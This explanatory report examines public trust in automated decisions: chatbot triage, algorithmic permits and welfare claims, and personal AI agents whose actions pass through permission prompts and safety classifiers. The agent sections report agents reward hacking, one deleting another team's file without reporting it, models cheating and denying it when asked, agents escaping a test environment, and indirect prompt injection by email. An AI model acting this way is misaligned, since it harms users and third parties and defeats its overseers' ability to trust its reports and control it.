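On 7 January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a feature that can advise people how urgently to see a clinician (triage). Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it with written cases in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a newer test of chatbot triage, reports that the feature recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6 per cent of clear emergencies and too much care in 64.8 per cent of cases that people could safely have managed at home. For psychiatric cases, *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across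 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found that the chatbots chose the right one of four urgency levels between 42.0 and 71.8 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

A user could hardly discover such an error rate from her own experience. If she asked about symptoms 20 times a year, one question in 200 concerned an emergency, and the chatbot underestimated half of the emergencies, she would get a dangerous answer about once in 20 years. Until then she would have good reason to be satisfied. In KFF's March poll, 92 per cent of people who had asked AI about physical health were at least somewhat satisfied.

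Tests on written cases leave out the patient, who has to describe her symptoms and then act on the reply. Bean and colleagues at Oxford tested that step in a randomised study, summarised in a later revision of *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024). They gave 1,298 members of the public medical scenarios from a set of ten, and compared participants who used one of three language models with a control group that did not. Those with a model were no better than the control group at choosing the right kind of care, and worse at identifying relevant conditions. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy fell from about 95 per cent when the models read the cases directly to about 35 per cent when members of the public described them.

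Participants had left out information the models needed and had trouble using the suggestions they got back. This casts some doubt on the confidence of KFF's monthly users, although they are a different group. Medical training may not solve the problem. In a 2024 trial of 50 physicians by Goh and colleagues, access to a language model did not significantly improve diagnostic reasoning. The Oxford participants were not ill, so they may have taken less care than real patients would. Newer models have also replaced the three in the study, but a more accurate model would not be enough by itself, since the old ones already did well when tested alone.

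A chatbot that asks better questions might help more. Between June 2025 and April 2026, Breda and colleagues at Google randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit health app, all with real symptoms, to one of five versions of a chatbot built on Google's Gemini. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four asked for more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. When participants reported a clinician's diagnosis, the researchers checked whether it was among the chatbot's first five. The four questioning versions were on average about 28 per cent more accurate than the user-led one. Those that followed standard medical questions were right in 77.5 per cent of cases and those that chose their own in 72.1 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

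The chatbot also did better than clinicians who read the same conversations, but the clinicians could not ask questions. The study relied on participants to report their diagnoses correctly, and Google was testing its own system. The study measured whether the list was right but, unlike the Oxford study, did not measure what people decided to do, so it can't show that patients would now choose the right care.

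Whether a chatbot is worth using depends on the alternative. A woman who has a doctor but consults only the chatbot gives up some accuracy for speed. If she has no doctor, the chatbot should be compared with what she would have done otherwise, which is closer to what the Oxford control group did. On that evidence, the older chatbots were quick and free but did not help her choose the right care.

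### Permits decided by software

People can ignore a chatbot they distrust, but refusing a decision by a public body is much harder, so researchers have studied which designs of automated systems people find most acceptable. Much like the taxi choice experiments, a conjoint experiment shows people pairs of systems whose features vary at random.

In *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, Horvath, James and colleagues (2023) describe an experiment they ran with 2,143 people in Britain in December 2019. Each participant compared five pairs of systems for deciding work visas and five for deciding residents' parking permits. For a random half of participants, parking permits depended on where the applicant lived, and officials had little discretion. For the rest, permits depended on need and caring responsibilities, and officials had a lot of discretion. In every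 system an algorithm made 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of the decision. The systems also differed in the algorithm's accuracy, their cost, the chance to appeal and the information available about the algorithm, but not in speed.

Respondents had to pick one of two systems, so they chose the average system half the time. Based on the published effects, they chose visa systems with 80 per cent accuracy about 41 per cent of the time and those with 99 per cent accuracy about 59 per cent of the time, a difference of 18 percentage points averaged over the other features shown on the cards. Raising the human share of the decision from nothing to 75 per cent increased how often they chose a visa system only from about 48 per cent to 52 per cent.

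| Change in the system | Work visa | Parking, little discretion | Parking, much discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% accuracy instead of 80% | +18 points | +15 | +11 |
| Cost of £100 instead of £10 | −8 | −18 | −18 |
| No appeal | −9 | −11 | −12 |
| No information about the algorithm | −3 | −5 | −3 |
| Humans make 75% of the decision instead of none | +4 | +3 | +1 |

The effects in the last row are all small, and the effect for parking with much discretion could be zero. For that task, people most preferred a human share of 25 per cent, perhaps because they did not trust officials to judge need. In both parking tasks, keeping personal data from other departments had an effect of 7 or 8 points, larger than that of any amount of human involvement.

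The parking figures give a rough estimate of how much money human involvement is worth to respondents. With little discretion, a system lost 10 points when its cost rose from £10 to £50, or a quarter of a point per pound. At that rate, the 3 points for human involvement are worth about £12, with a margin of error from zero to nearly £30, and the right to appeal is worth about £45. A modest saving would therefore compensate the average respondent for losing most of the human involvement in a decision, but not for losing the right to appeal it.

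Some respondents differed from the average. Among people who preferred dealing with officials in person or by phone to using an app, approval of visa systems rose from 47 per cent when humans had no share in the decision to 54 per cent when they had the largest share. Respondents could not reject AI altogether, and no system left the whole decision to a person. It is also unclear whose money they thought they were saving, because the list of features describes the cost as the applicant's, while the sample visa card shows the government paying it.

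Horvath and colleagues also asked respondents how fair each system was. The highest cost affected choices more than the highest accuracy did in all three tasks. Accuracy affected fairness ratings more than cost did, though only slightly more in the parking tasks. Respondents seem to have picked cheap systems without thinking them correspondingly fairer. This looks more like a trade-off than a change in how they judged the systems, since a low price that improved their whole view of a system should have raised their fairness ratings as much as it affected their choices.

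Nobody appears to have repeated the permit experiment in 2025 or 2026, so its results still describe opinion three years before ChatGPT. *Balancing Automation and Discretion* (Aljuneidi, Heuten and colleagues, 2026) studied how the stakes of a decision and the division of work between humans and AI affect citizens' views, but its 43 participants, who used a self-service kiosk, were too few to detect effects of a few points. Newer survey evidence suggests that people still want a human involved. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), which covered many everyday and work tasks, average trust was 3.41 for human workers, 3.43 for humans working with AI and 3.02 for AI agents alone. The survey's participants came from an online panel and the researchers' own networks, so they don't represent the public.

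### Faster welfare decisions

Speed is the benefit that governments most often expect from automating welfare claims. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2024), in *False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders*, measured how many mistakes people would accept for faster decisions. In 2022 they asked 987 Americans and 1,462 Britons to rate their preference between a public servant and an AI from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). In the American version, the public servant took eight weeks, while the AI was one to six weeks faster but wrongly rejected 5 to 30 per cent more claims. The British version concerned Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, with a four-week wait.

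Americans who answered for themselves would accept a loss of 2.4 percentage points in accuracy for each week saved, and Britons 5 points. The American wait is eight weeks and the British wait is four, so people in both countries would accept a loss of about two points for each tenth cut from the waiting time.

At the British rate, if 100 applicants each got an answer a week sooner, five more of them would be wrongly rejected, which is one wrongful rejection for every 20 weeks saved. At the American rate, there would be one for every 42 weeks saved.

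Speed also made up for the loss of a human decision-maker. When the AI was exactly as fast and accurate as the public servant, Britons rated it 45.4 on average, slightly below the neutral 50. Based on the published effects, each week saved raised the rating by roughly nine points, so saving about half a week would have brought it to 50.

But the average is a poor guide to the views of welfare claimants. Claimants in both countries rated the AI about six points lower than everyone else, although they were the ones who would have got their money sooner. They also bore the risk of a wrongful refusal. Other people overestimated claimants' willingness to accept the AI by 6.4 points in the United States and 4.2 in Britain, where Dong and colleagues paid them for accurate guesses. Only a fifth of the American sample received welfare, so the American average mostly reflects the risk that people would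 accept for someone else.

Some British participants also read that claimants could ask for redress if they felt the program had wrongly rejected them. They believed it, but their preferences did not change. This seems to conflict with the 9 to 12 points that Horvath and colleagues found for appeals. The difference may come from the method, since respondents in the Horvath study could compare systems with and without an appeal.

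### Seventy-one uses of AI at once

Most surveys of opinion about AI ask people for ratings rather than choices. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) asked a representative sample of 1,100 people in Germany about 71 things AI might do in the next decade, such as driving cars, treating patients and raising living standards. Each person rated a random 15 of these on six-point scales for likelihood, personal risk, usefulness, and how positive or negative they were overall.

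Perceived benefit and perceived risk together accounted for 96.4 per cent of the variation in the overall rating. The coefficient was 0.710 for benefit and −0.504 for risk, so benefit counted about 1.4 times as much. How much people liked a development was not significantly related to how likely they thought it was.

These coefficients would arise if people judged benefit and risk separately and gave benefit more weight. They would also arise from the affect heuristic, in which people have a single good or bad feeling about each use and rate the ones they like as useful, safe and good. In that case, the low risk ratings would be estimates shifted by that feeling.

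The published numbers allow a partial test. When two standardised predictors explain a rating, the share of variation they explain depends on the two coefficients and on r, the correlation between the predictors:

0.964 = 0.710² + 0.504² − 2 × 0.710 × 0.504 × r

r ≈ −0.29

People thus rated the uses they found more beneficial as only somewhat less risky. The same arithmetic gives a correlation of 0.86 between benefit and the overall rating, and −0.71 between risk and the overall rating. If a single feeling drove all three ratings and the overall rating captured it, the correlation between risk and benefit should be about 0.86 × −0.71, or −0.61. The actual correlation is half as strong. Respondents must have distinguished somewhat between useful and safe, which counts against a pure shifted estimate.

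The test is limited because an explained share as high as 96.4 per cent probably describes the average ratings of the 71 statements, and averages can hide how individuals form their judgments. A feeling could also have shifted some risk ratings without producing all of them. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), which used similar short scenarios, cautions that such ratings capture emotional reactions more than careful weighing.

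The ratings can't show that people are making an informed trade either, because that would require them to judge the risk roughly correctly, and nobody yet knows how risky most of these future uses will be. The surveys are also weak evidence of how people view risks to others. *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024) asked people in Germany and China the same questions, including some about risk to society, but dropped those answers because they so closely matched the answers about personal risk. People who don't separate the two in a questionnaire may still do so when a real system harms someone else.

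Researchers could settle more of this by adapting the fare experiment to tell a random half of respondents that a use of AI also saves money or time. Only 12.4 per cent of the studies that Biały and colleagues reviewed used survey experiments.

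## Personal AI agents and the permissions people grant

When a chatbot gives bad advice about a headache, the user still decides whether to follow it, but a personal AI agent can both make a decision and carry it out. If a woman asks one to find her a yoga class, it can read her calendar, search the web, log in to a studio's site, pay with her stored card and email a friend the time.

At each step, the language model writes a request, known as a tool call, for an action such as opening a page or sending a message. Ordinary software carries out the request through the user's accounts and returns the result, which the model uses to write its next request. Each action looks like the user's own to the studio or the mail provider.

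A permission prompt displays an agent's request and waits for the user to approve it. If a task takes twenty steps and each one needs approval, the user saves some typing but still has to sit there. Each confirmation she gives up frees her to do something else, but it also removes a chance to stop a wrong payment. A taxi company can cut its fares without making its cars more dangerous, but skipping an agent's prompts both saves time and adds risk, so it is harder to change the benefit while holding the risk constant.

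### Who has signed up

OpenAI launched its personal agents, called Dots, on 29 September 2026. Each one is always on and has its own cloud computer, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). Capelouto (2026) reported in *OpenAI unveils its Muse competitor* that they also work with the office messaging services Slack and Microsoft Teams. Depending on which accounts the user has connected, Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases without being told to. At first only people paying $100 a month could use them. On 2 December OpenAI opened them to $20 subscribers, and to Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*).

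Meta's rival agent, Muse, spread faster. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts in a month and a half, the broadcaster CNA reported. That is under 3 per cent of the two countries' population, and these users could all be unusually trusting, so the figure does not conflict with the online survey in which people trusted AI agents working alone less than human workers. The number of accounts also does not show how much access people gave Muse.

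OpenClaw, an open-source agent, is a clearer case of people accepting a known danger. Early in 2026 its users gave it wide access to their computers and accounts despite public security warnings. No employer or monopoly forced them to, so most of them did not accept the risk out of resignation. They could have learned from the warnings that the risk existed, but not how likely they were to lose their own files or money. Some users probably decided that the help was worth a danger of unknown size, and others probably didn't think about it.

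### What approval has to catch

The best evidence of how people respond to permission prompts comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers. Until August 2026 it normally asked before it changed a file or ran a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97 per cent of these prompts. Resilient Cyber's newsletter article *The human in the loop illusion* gives an earlier figure of 93 per cent.

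Anthropic suggests that so high a rate means many users click without reading, but the rate alone isn't enough to establish this. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful. A user who read everything and refused only the harmful request would approve 99.9 per cent, which is more than real users do. At a 97 per cent approval rate, a user refuses 30 requests in 1,000, and at least 29 of them are harmless. The approval step protects her only if the harmful request is among those 30. If she refused at random, the chance of that would be 3 per cent, or 7 per cent at the older approval rate.

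Anthropic paid for a test of whether people refuse dangerous permission requests. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 of them, or 13.6 per cent, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

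Anthropic ran the same commands through an automated classifier that tries to block actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. It blocked 937 of the 1,053. The testers stopped only six of those it let through, so a person and the classifier together would have caught 943.

The table applies these rates to 10,000 requests, ten of them harmful. A programmer who gets 100 prompts a day would see 10,000 in about five months of work.

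| Who or what answers the prompts | Harmful requests stopped, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Someone who refuses 3% at random | 0.3 |
| Testers after 50 or more prompts | 0.5 |
| The average tester | 1.4 |
| Testers early in a session | 1.7 |
| Anthropic's automated check | 8.9 |

The testers had none of their own files at risk, so people guarding their own work may do better. Anthropic also published the results to justify a change to its product. But the gap between 14 and 89 per cent is too wide to be explained by carelessness with somebody else's project, and the drop during a session is as expected if people get used to prompts and stop reading them.

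### What careful checking costs

Getting used to prompts may look lazy, but the time that checking takes is a real cost. Suppose that reading a request properly takes 30 seconds, clicking through it takes five, and the user values her time at $20 an hour. Suppose also that careful reading catches every harmful request, while clicking catches 13.6 per cent. Over 1,000 requests, one of them harmful:

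careful reading: 1,000 × 30 seconds = 8.3 hours, or $167, to stop 1 harmful action

clicking through: 1,000 × 5 seconds = 1.4 hours, or $28, to stop 0.136 of one

$28 ÷ 0.136 = about $204 for each harmful action stopped

Answering an agent's permission requests, whether by reading them or just clicking through, is worth a user's time only if a harmful action would cost her at least about $170 to $200. If the worst the agent can do is overwrite a draft, she is right to stop checking. If it can empty her bank account, she should read every request, since clicking through makes her feel in control when she mostly isn't.

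A user would do much better to read only the permission requests that matter than to read them all. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of about a million tool calls by its business customers' agents, found that only 0.8 per cent of actions appeared irreversible. If all the serious harm lay in those actions, she would have to read eight requests in every 1,000. At 30 seconds each, that would take four minutes and cost $1.33 of her time at $20 an hour. The 0.8 per cent is uncertain because Anthropic's own model classified the actions, and some reversible harm is expensive. Still, the estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 100 before reading every request became the better plan.

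Claude Code users seem to pay attention when the decision is bigger. They reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3 per cent of single requests. Many of these rejections probably reflect disagreement about how to do the job, since a programmer can turn down a perfectly safe plan. But they show that people who approve almost every single request are able to say no.

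### Giving up, or watching instead

People who stop approving each step may have given up on oversight because it is tedious, or they may now let the agent work while they watch and step in when something goes wrong. In its August publication, Anthropic stressed the problem of users clicking "approve" reflexively, while in its February publication it argued that experienced users were still supervising, but in a different way.

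The February argument rests on two trends in Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was more than 40 per cent. Over a similar range of experience, users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, up from 5 per cent. A turn is the agent's work between one user instruction and the next. If people were simply losing interest, interruptions should have fallen.

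Their reasons for interrupting weaken the argument. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17 per cent). Others had enough help to go on alone, wanted to take the next step themselves, or had changed their minds about the task. The published list covers only about two thirds of interruptions, so some of the rest may have been about danger. But most of the listed interruptions were attempts to get better work out of the agent, which takes a different skill from spotting a harmful command.

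The trends also don't show that any one person changed. The study covered people who had signed up since 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by February averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been relaxed about approvals from their first week, while more nervous people may have tried the tool and left. The same selection effect makes robotaxi riders hard to compare with everyone else.

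Some of the extra freedom seems to track performance. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Calibrated users would do roughly the same if they judged the agent by whether its code worked. But success at writing code is weak evidence of how often the agent deletes something it shouldn't.

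The data on customers' agents fit either explanation. People were involved in some way in 87 per cent of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving each step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of them, so people check least where errors are hardest to see. Anthropic treats these shares as upper limits, because its classifier sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

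One engineer's habits fit both explanations. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, a collection of customer stories, a programmer named Kai says, "I don't want to sit there and click approve all the time". He usually opens three or four sessions at once and looks in on them when he needs to. But when the agent reviews a colleague's code for him, he checks each comment himself. He accepts more risk for his own work than for other people's. This is a welcome exception to the rule that people weigh only their own benefit and danger, though Anthropic chose which customers to feature.

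Watching an agent works best for software, because a programmer can run the code, see that it fails and restore the old version. Nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's study came from software engineering, a concentration The Decoder reported under the headline *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Someone whose agent answers her mail can't test a message before a client reads it. Dots may have nobody watching it, since an always-on agent is meant to work while its owner is asleep or in a meeting. The explanation that flatters users most, that they are watching their agents, is therefore least likely to hold for the products that ordinary people are now buying.

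### When the company sets the default

In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans. People who had already chosen another setting kept it, though some got a prompt asking whether to switch. In late October the company announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. The software now allows actions that the classifier judges safe. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent tries another approach or asks the user.

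Convenience was part of Anthropic's case for the setting from the beginning. *Auto mode for Claude Code*, which introduced it, described asking permission every time as a safe default but noted that this kept users from starting a large task and walking away. In August, Anthropic reported that business customers who used the setting submitted about 25 per cent more code changes. Keen programmers may be more likely to switch it on and may also write more code, so the setting may account for only part of the difference.

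It also compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3 per cent contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. The comparison covers only flagged sessions, so these aren't rates of harm in everyday use. Users also chose their own setting and may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work. The test with 1,053 testers is stronger evidence because the people and the classifier were given the same commands.

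For most users the change is probably an improvement. Before that, 62 per cent had at some point told the program to stop asking about certain commands or turned the checks off altogether, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with no checks. A classifier that misses one dangerous command in nine is much better than that. But from August onwards, the number of people who let the agent act alone is weak evidence of how much they trust it, because many never made the choice and the figure mostly reflects a company's decision.

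Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* acknowledges that AI companies' published analyses often address the companies' own questions, and it describes a pilot in which three outside institutions designed studies of Anthropic's usage data. Until there are more such studies, most of what is known about permissions will still come from one company and its programmers.

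### How differently agents behave

Users who neither approve an agent's actions nor watch it work depend on it to behave well, and agents differ widely in how well they behave. On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes results from its safety tests. One test measures reward hacking, or cheating, in which an agent takes a shortcut that makes a task look complete. The tracker gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks.

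| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Several of these come from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), which also describes one of the cases. An agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting what it had done. The user would have seen a completed task, and the loss fell on people who had never chosen the agent.

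Someone who plans to step in when things go wrong has to know that something has gone wrong, and asking the agent may not help. When Britain's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

The small differences at the top of the table mean little. Claude Opus 5.5's uncertainty range is 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, so it could be nearly as honest as GPT-6.2 Sol or about as bad as Gemini 4 Neon. The gap between 4 and 50 per cent is too large for this uncertainty to explain. Gray Swan funds its public tests itself, but it also sells private tests to AI developers.

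The ranking also depends on which danger is considered. A stranger can hide instructions in an email, and an agent that reads it may follow them as if they came from its owner. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Google's newest models were among the strongest on Gray Swan's test of it. In a separate evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attacks worked against three Claude models using the automated check, while 5.8 per cent worked against OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol with a comparable setting. These results matter most to users who let an agent read mail from strangers, while cheating matters more to those who leave it to finish long jobs alone.

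### Whether anyone chooses by these figures

A rough calculation shows how much the differences could matter. If a user gives her agent ten tasks a week, or 520 a year, and one in 100 offers the kind of opening for cheating that Gray Swan builds into its scenarios, the agent would have 5.2 such openings a year. Suppose each case of cheating costs her $50 in lost work or money.

at 0.8%: 5.2 × 0.008 × $50 = $2 a year

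at 62.8%: 5.2 × 0.628 × $50 = $163 a year

If an agent at the bottom of the table cost $10 a month less than one at the top, she would save $120 a year in subscriptions but lose $161 more to cheating, so a well-informed user should refuse the discount. The three-dollar saving on a robotaxi was enough to make up for several times the ordinary risk because crashes are so rare, but the worst agents misbehave often enough to outweigh a modest saving. The result depends on her tasks, and if only one in 200 gave the agent a chance to cheat, the cheaper agent would be the better choice.

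There is no sign yet that people make this comparison. The 10 million people who had set up Muse accounts by October did so before the tracker existed. OpenAI launched Dots less than a day after delaying a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns, and two months after confirming that its agents had escaped from a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Dots ran on a different model, so the delay was no direct reason to avoid them. OpenAI still found enough demand to offer Dots more widely, and when it did, it promoted their lower running costs and their score on LifeVal, OpenAI's own measure of how well agents handle chores such as booking classes and ordering groceries.

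A subscriber who chose among OpenAI's models by price alone would not have suffered for it. GPT-6.2 Sol costs about a seventh as much to run as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on demanding everyday tasks, and it cheated in only 1.1 per cent of Gray Swan's runs. The subscriber would have been lucky, though, because a low price does not indicate how an agent will behave.

Even a subscriber who reads the tracker would have trouble using it, because Gray Swan tests models, not the products people buy, which may add their own checks. Forlini reported that OpenAI has also been sending different Dots tasks to different models since November to save computing power. The user can choose the company and the accounts she connects, but the company decides which model handles her email.

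## Discounts and small payments for personal data

A subscriber who connects an AI agent to her mailbox gives the company a lot of personal data, but the company doesn't offer her a separate price for it, so her decision doesn't show how much she values the data. Many car insurers do put a price on personal data, by offering a lower premium to drivers who let them record how they drive. Drivers can usually refuse and still buy the same cover.

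### Insurance that watches the driver

The insurer collects the data through a device that plugs into the car, a phone app or the car's own internet connection. Software scores the driver on hard braking, high speed, night driving and high mileage, all of which are associated with crashes. A good score lowers the premium when the driver renews her policy. According to Consumers' Checkbook's *Should You Let Your Insurer Invade Your Privacy*, a guide for American drivers, the saving can reach 30 or 40 per cent, but drivers the insurer judges risky may save nothing.

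Jin and Vasserman (2019), in *Buying Data from Consumers*, studied one of these programmes using records from the insurer that ran it, a large American company that they don't name. The records cover more than a million drivers in 22 states between 2012 and 2016. They matched each driver with the prices that the insurer's main competitors would have quoted.

The insurer invited new customers to join its monitoring programme just before showing them its prices. It told them which kinds of driving counted against them, but not how much each would change the premium. It then posted a device to those who agreed and recorded their driving for about 100 to 150 days. Across several such programmes at large insurers, the maximum renewal discount ranged from 20 to 50 per cent, and the maximum surcharge for bad driving from 5 to 20 per cent. In this insurer's programme, monitored drivers got an average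 discount of 7 per cent.

The score predicted crashes well. In the six months after the monitoring ended, the fifth of drivers with the best scores made about 60 per cent fewer claims than unmonitored drivers, and the fifth with the worst scores made about 40 per cent more.

In the three states that Jin and Vasserman used for their model, only 15.3 per cent of eligible drivers completed the monitoring. More than a quarter of those who started dropped out, mostly in the first two months, when they could leave without a penalty. Monitored insurance has become more common since then. Smartcar (2024), which sells car-data software to insurers, cites a survey by the research company J.D. Power in which participation more than doubled between 2016 and 2023.

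People drove more carefully while the device was in the car. Jin and Vasserman compared each monitored driver's claims during the programme with those afterwards, and used unmonitored drivers to remove any general trend. Monitored drivers made 23 per cent fewer claims in the first six months than later, or one fewer for every 111 drivers. The device recorded them for only part of that time, so the effect of a full six months would be about 30 per cent. The study concentrated on crashes involving at least two parties, so other road users also benefited, although they had not agreed to monitoring and received no discount.

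### Why most drivers refuse

Jin and Vasserman also modeled drivers' decisions to join. They estimated how much money each driver could expect to gain from monitoring, allowing for the chance of a surcharge, and compared this with her choice. Many drivers refused even though they could expect to gain. To account for these refusals, the researchers assigned each driver a personal cost of being monitored, which averages $93, meaning the average driver would join only if she expected to gain at least that much.

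The average total premium was $632 for six months, so the typical discount can be set against that cost, if it applied to the whole premium:

$632 × 7% = $44 every six months

$93 ÷ $44 = 2.1 renewals

The discount continued after drivers returned the device, so it would have made up for their reluctance in about a year. Drivers who refused might have saved less, because safer drivers were more likely to join.

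Jin and Vasserman inferred the $93 from behaviour, as Starr did with his death rates. It includes every reason for refusing that the model doesn't count separately, so it is not a price for privacy. The National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Voluntary Self-Monitoring in the Auto Insurance Market* (2021), suggests that it may reflect privacy concerns or the effort of driving more carefully. It could equally include the nuisance of installing the device, or not reading the offer properly. In the same model, the average driver gave up an estimated $284 a year by not switching to a cheaper insurer, which has nothing to do with being watched. In the 2021 version of their paper, Jin and Vasserman blame the low take-up on "large demand frictions", a term broad enough to cover all of this.

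Even so, monitored insurance comes closer to an informed trade than most exchanges of data for money. The driver knows what the insurer records. The terms that Jin and Vasserman describe barred the insurer from reselling data that identified her, and it didn't use the recordings to settle claims. If she drove badly, a 20 per cent surcharge on the average premium would cost her $126 every six months, so she could put a rough limit on her loss even though she could not work out her likely discount.

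She could also refuse at no cost, since the insurer did not raise its prices for unmonitored drivers when it introduced the programme. That depends on competition, because car insurance is compulsory and an insurer without rivals could keep raising prices for unmonitored drivers until they agreed to monitoring. They might agree out of resignation, and the insurer's records would look much the same as if they had agreed willingly. In Jin and Vasserman's model, competition keeps the most profitable surcharge for refusing down to 2.7 per cent, and the insurer earns more by raising the discount for joining from 5 to 22.1 per cent.

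### Driving data without the discount

Hill (2024), a technology reporter at the *New York Times*, reported that insurers had spent two decades trying to enrol drivers in monitoring plans and had turned to other sources of data when privacy-minded customers held back. She wrote that drivers can see their credit scores but have a harder time finding out their driving scores, which insurers can get.

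In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, accused General Motors and its connected-car service OnStar of collecting precise locations and driving behaviour from millions of vehicles without properly telling drivers or getting their consent, and of selling the data. *FTC Issues Proposed Order Against GM and OnStar*, the law firm Hunton's account of the complaint, lists the details sold, including every instance of hard braking, late-night driving and speeding. The buyers included consumer reporting agencies, which compile credit reports. According to the complaint, insurers used these reports to set prices and refuse cover.

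The FTC also alleged that General Motors used a misleading process to enrol drivers in OnStar and its Smart Driver feature. The company settled, and the agency finalised its order in January 2026, according to MLex's *US FTC finalizes order settling claims that GM, OnStar sold geolocation data* (2026). The order bars General Motors from giving location or driving data to consumer reporting agencies for five years. For twenty years, the company must also let customers see their data, opt out and, where the technology allows, limit location tracking, according to GRC Report's *FTC Draws a Hard Line on Connected Car Data*.

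The measurements were much like those in the voluntary programme, but these drivers got no discount and, on the FTC's account, no real chance to refuse. Other road users lost out too, because a driver who doesn't know she is being recorded has no reason to brake more gently. The voluntary programme produced a total gain of about $13 per driver per year, about two thirds of which came from safer driving during monitoring. Secret collection loses that safety gain and keeps only the gain from helping insurers sort their customers.

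Texas has similarly accused the insurer Allstate and its data company, Arity, of paying app developers millions of dollars to build tracking software into their apps, according to WilmerHale's *Texas AG Brings First Ever Lawsuit Under a State Comprehensive Privacy Law* (2025). They allegedly looked for apps that already used location, such as Life360 and Fuel Rewards, so that users would not notice. The software could record a phone's position and speed every 15 seconds or less, and the resulting database covered more than 45 million Americans. Allstate said in InsuranceNewsNet's *Texas AG Ken Paxton sues Allstate over collection of driver data* that consumers consent "in a simple and transparent way" and that Arity complies with the law.

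Paying the drivers themselves would have cost far more, about $4.2 billion if all 45 million had wanted $93 each. Some would have accepted less, because an app running in the background takes no effort, but paying the developers cost millions rather than billions, which explains why a company might prefer to deal with them.

The courts have not yet decided whether the users consented, because the case has stalled over where Texas can bring it. In April 2025 a Texas judge ruled that the state could not sue Allstate Corporation or Arity there because neither had enough presence in Texas (Bloomberg Law, *Allstate Ends Texas Data Collection Claims in Latest Paxton Blow*, 2025). At a hearing about Arity on 21 May 2026, the appeal judges seemed divided (Bloomberg Law, *Allstate Defense to Paxton App Tracking Suit Splits Texas Court*, 2026). The press does not appear to have reported a ruling since.

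### Friends' addresses for a pizza

People often say in surveys that they care about privacy and then give up their data for very little. Researchers call this the privacy paradox. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (Cofone, 2026) describes an early experiment in which nearly 90 per cent of respondents said they were highly concerned about privacy, and almost 90 per cent agreed to give their full name and address for a loyalty card.

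The best-known field evidence comes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where a student club offered every undergraduate $100 in Bitcoin in autumn 2014. Athey, Catalini and Tucker (2017), in *The Digital Privacy Paradox*, used the sign-up process as an experiment. The 3,108 students who signed up began by rating how much they minded if other students, the company behind their digital wallet or the government could trace their payments. The form asked everyone for five friends' email addresses. A random half got an extra question, which offered a free pizza to share with friends if they listed three of them.

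The researchers counted a student as protecting her friends' privacy if every address she gave was invalid. Among the students who saw both questions, 5 per cent gave only invalid addresses without the offer of pizza and 2.5 per cent did with it. Students who had said they cared a lot about privacy responded to the offer much as the others did. Athey and colleagues concluded that small incentives may explain the privacy paradox.

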